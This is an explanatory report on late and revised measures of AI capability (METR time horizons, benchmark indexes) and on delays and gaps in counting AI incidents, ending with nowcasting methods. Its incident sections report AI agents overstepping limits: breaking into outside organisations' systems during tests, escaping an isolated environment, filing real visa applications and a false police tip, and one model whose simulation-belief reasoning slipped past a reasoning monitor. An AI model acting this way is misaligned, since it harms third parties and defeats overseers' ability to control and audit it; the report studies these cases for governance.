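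Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans matter most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best models.

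### Why some errors leave the doubling time alone

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks through the whole calculation. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the set of tasks, however, had changed it by a fifth.

The way the doubling time is calculated explains these results. It comes from the slope of a line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. If METR's professionals were slow and every task really took half as long as recorded, every horizon would be twice too long, but every logarithm would be too high by the same amount, so the slope would still be right. Independent errors in individual tasks partly cancel. Only an error that differs between old and new models can change the slope, and the January revision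 changed it by lowering the old horizons and raising the new ones.

It is hard to say whether the published horizon levels are too high or too low. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a failed attempt is evidence that a task is hard. METR's own adjustment for noisy times has the opposite effect on the best models, lowering their horizons.

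ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that might change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated horizons of the newest models would be too low. METR's note on limitations describes a similar problem. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run trend is less affected by such errors because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000.

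Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the more basic assumption that a tenfold increase in the horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

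Their curves also predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than METR's method did, on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% ranges. (The two GPT-4 versions in the January table have horizons of this length.) The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

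They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of the models' relative abilities, even where its figures in minutes are questionable. Whether this will hold for much longer tasks is unknown, because difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond the range of the current tasks.

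### Indexes built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does not measure capability in minutes. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. The ECI applies this method to a table of models and benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian explain that this lets Epoch combine many benchmarks into one number, but that the number is harder to interpret. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

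Under this method, past scores can change when Epoch adds a benchmark. In the simplest version of such a model, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention and only differences between scores are meaningful. Those differences can also change, because a new benchmark changes the estimated abilities of the models that took it. That changes the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks those models took, which in turn changes the scores of models that never took the new one. A government that wrote "ECI above 165" into a rule would therefore have to specify which release of the scores it meant.

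The mix of benchmarks can determine which model comes first. Astra leads on the overall index, but on the software engineering benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. If Epoch added enough software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 could take the lead without either company releasing anything.

Errors in the underlying tests, including marking errors, also affect an index. In its January revision, for example, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together about a third of the set. The reasons were generally that the instructions were confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring program had errors. Marking errors do the most damage when a decision requires high reliability. If they make 2% of tasks impossible to pass, no model can score above 98%, and METR notes that every model's 99% time horizon would then be zero.

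Lists of AI achievements also change. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Late readings and exhausted tests

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people must review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR also skips some models. In its May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

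These delays start only when METR gets access to a model, and developers use their models internally before release. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that benchmark performance was improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that data on additional internal models raised it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Mowshowitz adds that, with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Outsiders could not have closed this gap by testing public models faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence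 that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the estimate.

A test that has become too easy causes a different kind of delay. The longest TH1.1 tasks take a person about 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. As a model approaches a perfect score, the data contain less information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. If it passed every task, the formula would have no finite solution, because a longer horizon would always fit slightly better. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a wide range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated in early March, little more than a month after METR introduced the new tasks. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

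The ceiling may also bias the slope of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule of leaving out models measured above 16 hours when fitting the line. This is reasonable for each model taken alone, but a model whose true horizon is close to 16 hours stays in the data if noise lowers its reading and drops out if noise raises it. The remaining readings near the ceiling are therefore too low on average, which makes growth look slower than it is.

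Other tests have also become too easy to give precise estimates. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure how long a task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). Astra came so close to full marks that the estimate ranges from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The median forecast in earlier work with the same tasks was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

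METR responded to the ceiling on its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November, 196 days after its previous new reading. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the best horizon would have more than tripled during the 196 days in which METR published no new reading.

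A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 131 days in January for models since 2023. The newer figure reflects both newer models and different tasks, so the drop doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up. In the January revision, changing the tasks alone moved the doubling time by more than this difference. Separating the two effects requires running the same older models on both the old and the new tasks, as METR did in January.

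### What the same models do at work

Even with better tasks, a better curve and faster testing, METR's series would still measure performance on tests. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work has neither property. Revising the series won't show how much performance on tests differs from performance on real work, because the difference is present in every version. Measuring it requires a different kind of data, some of which OpenAI and Google published in late 2026.

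OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete, without human intervention, the research tasks that its staff delegate to them. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures can be converted into time horizons like METR's. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives just enough data to determine h and β in the formula for p. The resulting 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. If Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, it is about 18 times the October workplace figure. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff did not all use the same model.

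Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. For the same models, Naam's benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark horizons are weaker evidence because Naam reconstructed them from ECI scores and METR did not measure them. Still, the gap is more than tenfold in both calculations.

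Some of this gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might finish in two hours what would take such a person a day. The researcher's two-hour task would then be longer on METR's scale, and the true gap would be smaller than 18-fold.

Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's earlier research found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). A workplace horizon therefore depends on its mix of tasks as much as METR's does. OpenAI's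 *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company's systems can carry out some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, yet a month later agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Differences in the mix of tasks help explain how both could be true.

Where people judge the quality of the work, the results also fall short of what the benchmarks suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Google's safety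 report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. (Models that recognise when they are being tested may widen the difference between tests and use further.)

Planners most need to know whether the gap is stable. If workplace horizons were always one eighteenth of benchmark horizons, the benchmark's doubling time would also hold for workplace tasks, which would trail the benchmark by about 15 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing. The OpenAI figures support this, since a rise from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months is a doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for the benchmark. But the mix of tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated changed over those months. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers got better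 at choosing what to delegate, and understate it if they began delegating harder work.

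## How late and incomplete are counts of AI incidents?

Tests show only part of what can go wrong when AI systems act in the real world, so governments also count incidents. These counts are late for a different reason from capability scores. METR knows which models it hasn't tested yet, but an incident may happen without anyone realizing it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and neither the police nor the company noticed for more than two months.

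### Four dates for one incident

After an AI incident occurs, someone has to detect it, someone has to tell the victim or an authority, and someone has to make it public before it can appear in a public count. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Philadelphia case alone involves at least three different clocks.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates of one incident, its discovery and its disclosure. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it filled in the tip form on the police department's page about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September,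 told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later.

The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 83 days between the tip and its publication, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the remaining 11 days.

In late September Anthropic also found that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the US State Department. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that it filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The May application became public 19 to 23 weeks after it was filed.

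Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious cases that year, in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of them, and a follow-up in September added the fourth.

| Incident (all 2026) | Occurred | Detected | Victims told | Made public |
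|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Three break-ins during tests | from April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in during tests | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |

In every row, the longest delay came before the incident was detected. Other companies were slow to report incidents they already knew about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. It then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's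 test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Reporting deadlines would help with delays like these, whereas Anthropic needed to search for incidents earlier.

The date of detection can be uncertain. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on 23 July and identified the three break-ins the next day. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office asked for a second time whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. If someone had, the delay in detection was shorter than it appears and the delay in reporting was longer.

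Accounts published quickly may also need revising, as statistical offices' first estimates of GDP do. OpenAI apologised to Australia for sharing nothing until it had finished its internal investigation. Anthropic published its July account within a week of finding the break-ins, and later had to revise its explanation. It first described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that their behaviour was misaligned.

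The choice of date also changes how a series rises and falls. Counting by date of publication puts the false tip and all 20 visa applications in October 2026, although none of them occurred that month. A decision-maker who wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous needs counts by date of occurrence. But a registry should keep the other dates too, because statisticians use past delays to estimate how many recent incidents are still missing.

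### How one disclosure led to the discovery of earlier incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar incidents in its own records two days later. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

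Anthropic reports that the two victims it reached had not noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents would probably not have appeared in any count.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found the January break-in in a set that the search had missed. A count of the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed from these tests would have been zero for January to March until 9 September, 162 days after the quarter ended, when it rose to one. The count for the months from April onwards rose from zero to three on 30 July.

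*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other firms had similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

The incident count for early 2026 changed because a competitor published a report in July. An analyst who had studied earlier reporting delays could not have predicted the change. GDP revisions are easier to anticipate because statistical offices make them on a timetable, so users know roughly when to expect a better figure. The detections also came in a cluster, so a chart by publication date would show a sudden wave of break-ins in the summer, although they had begun in January.

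A company can search for past incidents only as far back as its records go. Anthropic generally stores the records of its benchmark tests, so it could find in August something that had happened in January. If a developer deletes its transcripts after three months, its counts for older periods will look final because the evidence that could change them no longer exists.

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It covered about 3,400 times as many records as the first search, so it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's count of serious break-ins in these records is now close to complete. The count of milder events was still growing. The false tip and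 the visa applications came to light in late September, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats them as significantly less severe.

Some kinds of incident are also easier to miss. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three break-ins from its July account. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, because the model concluded that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted its reasoning. A count that relied on such monitors would therefore have left out the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three.

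### What developers have to report

A legal duty to report should make counts less dependent on what companies choose to search for and disclose. The Hugging Face breach was the first prominent test of the existing laws and exposed gaps in them. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The breach injured no one, and the threshold in California's law, SB 53, is a "critical safety incident", which mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

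OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most powerful models. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to report "serious incidents". Fischer and Presta explain that the breach arguably falls outside the definition because it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

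The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. As published in July 2025, it turns the Act's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline would make little sense if a cybersecurity breach could never be a serious incident, which supports the view that OpenAI had to report.

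US federal law contains no clear duty to report a breakout. After the visa applications came to light, the White House's AI task force announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement left unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

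The table compares the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Not required | Not clearly covered |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required | Not clearly covered |
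| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Not required | Not clearly covered |
| White House statement | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Not specified | Not specified |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | A "control incident" | None binding | Covered | Covered |

The state deadlines come from Fischer and Presta, and the gaps in the last two columns for the EU and the states are inferred from GovAI's recommendations for filling them. California's 15 days start at discovery. The California State Assembly analysis counts them from the incident, which would be unworkable for a case like the Philadelphia tip, where the deadline would have passed eight weeks before anyone knew of the incident. Counted from discovery, the deadline would have been 13 October. Anthropic notified the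 police six days before that date, which would have been six days too late for a 72-hour deadline.

Neither deadline applied, however, because a false tip that went to spam falls far short of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold that the three states share. A count based on mandatory state reports could therefore have been zero in a year of repeated break-ins by AI agents. Lowering the threshold would improve the count more than shortening the deadline would.

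California exempts AI incident reports from public records requests, so the public would not see much of what the state collects. The reports go to legislators and the governor instead, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, so an incident from January 2026 could go unreported to the public for almost a year. According to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, each annual report covers the incidents that officials have reviewed since the last one, so it counts incidents by date of review, like the AI Incident Database's quarterly figures.

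The federal guidance has a much broader trigger. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so a count of control incidents would leave out many cases of misuse.

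Even with this definition, two careful officials could classify the same case differently. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. The Philadelphia tip is less clear, since Anthropic had told Claude not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms. In the break-ins, Claude had been told to attack a target, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable until standards for AI incidents exist.

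GovAI makes seven recommendations. Two would broaden the set of events covered to include near misses and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Others would make it easier to attribute an action to a particular agent, have independent investigators examine serious cases, and require developers to preserve specified data. GovAI also wants governments to try legal protections for companies that report early and candidly, and to check that developers fix what went wrong and share the lessons. Broader coverage would raise the count as soon as it took effect. Preserved data and better attribution would raise it more gradually, and would also add incidents to past periods. Any government that adopts these proposals should expect a break in the series and mark it.

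### Counts built from news

Public counts of AI incidents come mostly from news coverage, because official reports are confidential or don't exist yet. The OECD's monitor groups articles about the same event into one entry and labels it an incident if it involves actual harm, a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm, or complementary information if it updates an earlier event. Each label comes with an AI-generated explanation.

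The OECD monitor applies the label "AI hazard" broadly. A July 2026 entry, *BIS Warns AI Boom May Obscure Central Banks' Economic Signals*, gives that label to the bulletin in which Aldasoro and colleagues warned that AI makes it harder to judge whether an economy is overheating. No AI system had malfunctioned or been misused, but the monitor counted the bulletin because misjudged monetary policy could plausibly harm the economy. A June 2026 entry, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns*, treats a government order as a hazard too.

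These labels are defensible under a definition based on plausible harm, but they mean the hazard count can rise because economists publish a warning or a government acts on one. Hazards and incidents should be kept in separate series, because an official who adds them together and reads the total as a measure of harm would be counting reactions to AI along with AI's effects.

At the AI Incident Database, human editors decide whether a news story describes a new incident or adds to an existing one, and their decisions can change a count a great deal. Anthropic's October disclosures could count as one incident (the company's announcement), two (the tip and the visa applications) or 21 (every false submission). In the earlier break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one organisation in four separate runs, while a single run by Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside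 systems installed. The Opus 4.7 case is therefore the larger of the two if editors count runs, but the smaller if they count affected systems.

Duplicates are hard to remove when accounts of an incident leave out names. Anthropic's October report mentions sensitive forms on real websites but doesn't identify the organisations, partly at their request. The State Department's role became public through the press. An editor with both the report and the press coverage has to judge whether they describe the same event, and a wrong guess means the database either counts one incident twice or merges two into one.

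Whether an event enters a news-based count depends on media attention. Journalists who had spent the summer writing about rogue agents had good reason to cover a police tip caught by a spam filter in October. A year earlier, the same tip might have received one line in a company's technical report, or no mention at all. The count can therefore rise after one dramatic incident because reporters are looking for similar ones. Editors also look for incidents, as they did when they searched old press coverage in Kosovo for the AI Incident Database.

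Old entries can also change category as facts emerge. A database that relied on Anthropic's July account of the break-ins would have classified their cause as operational failure, then had to change it to misalignment six weeks later. That correction would alter the trend in each category but leave the total the same.

### More harm, more use or better reporting?

Suppose a count of AI incidents doubles in a year. A simple identity helps to sort the possible reasons:

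published incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share that becomes public

Exposure is the amount of AI activity in which an incident could happen, such as the number of tasks people give to AI agents. The figures below are invented, and each of the last three rows doubles one factor.

| Case | Agent tasks (millions) | Incidents per million tasks | Share made public | Published incidents | Actual incidents |
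|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 5 | 10% | 50 | 500 |
| AI becomes more dangerous | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| People use AI more | 200 | 5 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reporting improves | 100 | 5 | 20% | 100 | 500 |

The published count is 100 in all three cases. Actual harm has doubled in two of them, and only one involves AI that is more dangerous per task. A government might respond to more dangerous AI with stricter testing, and to heavier use with more capacity to handle incidents. Better reporting would be good news. In practice, risk per task, use and reporting all change at once. If use tripled while the count doubled and reporting stayed the same, the risk per task would have fallen by a third.

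Neither the OECD's monitor nor the AI Incident Database can supply the exposure figure, because news coverage does not record tasks in which nothing went wrong. Exposure can also grow abruptly. Matias and Zhang report that an agent system Meta released in September 2026 quickly reached more than four million users.

Developers do have the records to calculate incident rates, but the result depends on the denominator. Anthropic's July search found six break-in runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Dividing the seven runs now known by the 481 million transcripts in the later search gives about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. A developer that wanted to look safe could choose the larger denominator. The July rate is more useful because it covers runs in which the model could have reached the internet, which was probably not possible in most of the 481 million transcripts.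 It isn't exact either, because the July search missed the set of transcripts that held the fourth incident.

Distinguishing better detection from more harm requires keeping the search effort constant. A developer could review a random sample of transcripts each quarter with the same tools and criteria. When the tools improve, it could run the new ones on old samples, much as METR tested old models on its new tasks. It could also plant known incidents in the sample to see what share the reviewers find.

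The four dates allow an easier check, which is based on the arithmetic above and not on the incident literature. Better detection should uncover many old incidents and raise the counts for earlier periods as well as the latest one, whereas an increase in danger from AI should mainly raise recent counts. The disclosures of July to September 2026 added incidents from January and April, which fits better detection but doesn't rule out growing danger. The check fails when companies have deleted their old records, because better detection would then add only recent cases.

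The count of severe incidents depends less on how hard anyone searches, because a death or a long hospital shutdown is hard to overlook. If reports of minor incidents triple while reports of severe ones stay flat, better reporting is a more likely explanation than a real rise. This comparison needs a common severity scale, which does not exist yet. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance recommends that organisations score their own incidents and lists severity scores among the areas for future work. Severe incidents are also rare, so it could take years to see a trend in them.

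Near misses are more frequent than incidents, and they become more important as safeguards improve. If a monitor blocks an agent just before it breaks into another company's system, the event is a near miss, not an incident. A developer that installs such monitors could report fewer incidents while its models attempt break-ins as often as before. Readers would need counts of both incidents and near misses to see that the decline came from better safeguards.

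All of these remedies require the developer to be able to see what its models do. Developers usually can't do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Matias and Zhang argue that reporting duties should extend to the other businesses that help deploy a model. Until those duties are extended, counts will be most complete for the companies that keep and search their own records. Anthropic's list of incidents is long partly because the company searched 481 million transcripts. A short list from another developer could mean that its models behave better or that the developer has not searched.

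## How can the present be estimated from late and preliminary readings?

Officials need to know how capable AI systems are now and how much harm they are doing, but the newest figures describe an earlier date and may still be revised. Economists, insurers and epidemiologists have long worked with figures like these, and they have methods for estimating the current value from the data available so far. The best method for an indicator depends first on the kind of error in its early readings.

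### News or noise?

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, described two extremes. A revision is noise if the first reading was the true value plus a random error, perhaps from a clerical mistake or an unrepresentative sample. It is news if the first reading was an efficient forecast, meaning one that already made full use of the data available that day, so that the revision reflects only what arrived afterwards. Two regressions tell them apart:

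revision = a + b × first reading

revision = c + d × revised reading

If revisions are news, a and b are zero. If high first readings usually came down later, the statisticians could spot the pattern and publish lower ones. But d is positive, because forecasts made with little data are cautious and understate large movements. If revisions are noise, b is negative, because an unusually high first reading probably contains a positive error that the revision removes, and d is zero, because a random error is unrelated to the true value. A quicker check is to compare the spread of earlier and later vintages. Later vintages vary more if revisions are news and less if they are noise.

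If revisions are news, users should take the first reading as it stands, since only waiting will improve on it. If revisions are noise, users should move the reading towards what they expected beforehand, and b shows how far. With a b of −0.5, revisions tend to remove half of any unusual movement.

Mankiw and Shapiro ran these tests on 28 quarters of US gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) from 1976 to 1982, and the revisions looked like news. The standard deviation of growth in current dollars rose from 4.0 percentage points in the earliest estimate to 5.7 in the final one. The result was less decisive for inflation-adjusted growth, but there too the slope b was only −0.01 for the whole revision from the estimate published 15 days after the quarter to the final one. Interest rates and share prices did not help predict the revisions. Although the preliminary estimates appeared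 efficient, they were still imprecise. When one showed no growth, the final figure had only an 80 percent chance of falling between −2.8 and +2.8 percent.

Early figures for the US money stock had the opposite pattern and looked like true values plus random error. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest the difference comes from how the two agencies worked. The statisticians who compiled GNP met to evaluate and adjust their estimates before release. The Federal Reserve was responsible for both controlling and measuring the money stock, so it may have been reluctant to use its judgment to adjust the figures.

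METR's first time-horizon estimates should contain noise, as first readings of the money stock do, because METR publishes the value from its fitted curve without pulling surprising results towards the trend. This is an inference from the method, since the seven models METR re-estimated in January 2026 are too few to test it. In logarithms, the correlation between their first values and their revisions is 0.85, which fits neither news (zero) nor noise (negative), and it falls to 0.13 without the two GPT-4 versions. Even if half the variation in first readings were noise, a test on seven models would detect it only about half the time. All seven revisions also have the same main cause, a new set of tasks, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. Mankiw and Shapiro avoided that problem by using GNP series with constant definitions.

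### How far to trust a surprising reading

The correction for noise combines the reading with a forecast made before it arrived:

estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

K is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the user ignores the reading, and at 1 the user ignores the forecast. To find the best value, suppose that the true value is above the forecast by u and that the reading is above the true value by e. The estimate then misses the true value by (1 − K)u − Ke. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the miss is

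(1 − K)² × forecast variance + K² × noise variance

which is smallest when

K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + noise variance)

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so doublings are a convenient unit for the errors. Suppose the trend forecast for a new model is a horizon of 4 hours and the tests give 8 hours, one doubling higher. If the forecast and the reading each have a standard deviation of half a doubling, both variances are 0.25 and K is 0.5. The best estimate is therefore half a doubling above the forecast, or 5.7 hours. Its standard deviation is 0.35 doublings, smaller than that of the forecast or the reading, and its 95% range is about 3.5 to 9.2 hours.

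Half a doubling is a realistic standard deviation for the noise. Metavert gives a 95% range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. That range spans just under two doublings, and a 95% range is about four standard deviations wide. The first published range for the same model was much wider, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. With that range, the standard deviation is about 0.9 doublings and K falls to 0.24, so a surprise of one doubling would have justified moving the estimate by only about a quarter of a doubling.

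The forecast error is harder to judge because the trend itself is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Over six months, forecasts based on these two rates differ by 0.9 doublings. A planner who considers the rates equally likely and forecasts the midpoint will be off by more than 0.4 doublings whichever rate is correct, before counting other sources of error.

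One surprising model should move the estimate only part of the way to its reading, but several in a row should move it most of the way. The Kalman filter, the standard method for repeating this correction, starts each forecast from the previous estimate. If the forecast error grows back to half a doubling by the time of each new reading, K stays at 0.5. Three models in a row that read one doubling above the old trend then move the estimate to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 doublings above it. A planner who kept returning to the old trend would repeat the mistake the Council of Economic Advisers made in the 1970s.

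K accounts only for random error, so users should remove any known bias first. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests, very tentatively, that the 80% time horizons should be about 20% higher. K also doesn't correct errors that affect both the forecast and the reading. If every recorded human time were too long, a new reading would still be consistent with the forecast, and no choice of K would reveal the mistake.

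As models approach the highest level a test can measure, noise grows and K, the weight given to a new reading, shrinks. The range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a K of about 0.2 if the forecast error is still half a doubling. Above 16 hours, where METR considers its TH1.1 measurements unreliable, the estimate is little more than the trend forecast. An official who needs to know about the strongest models has to find other evidence or wait.

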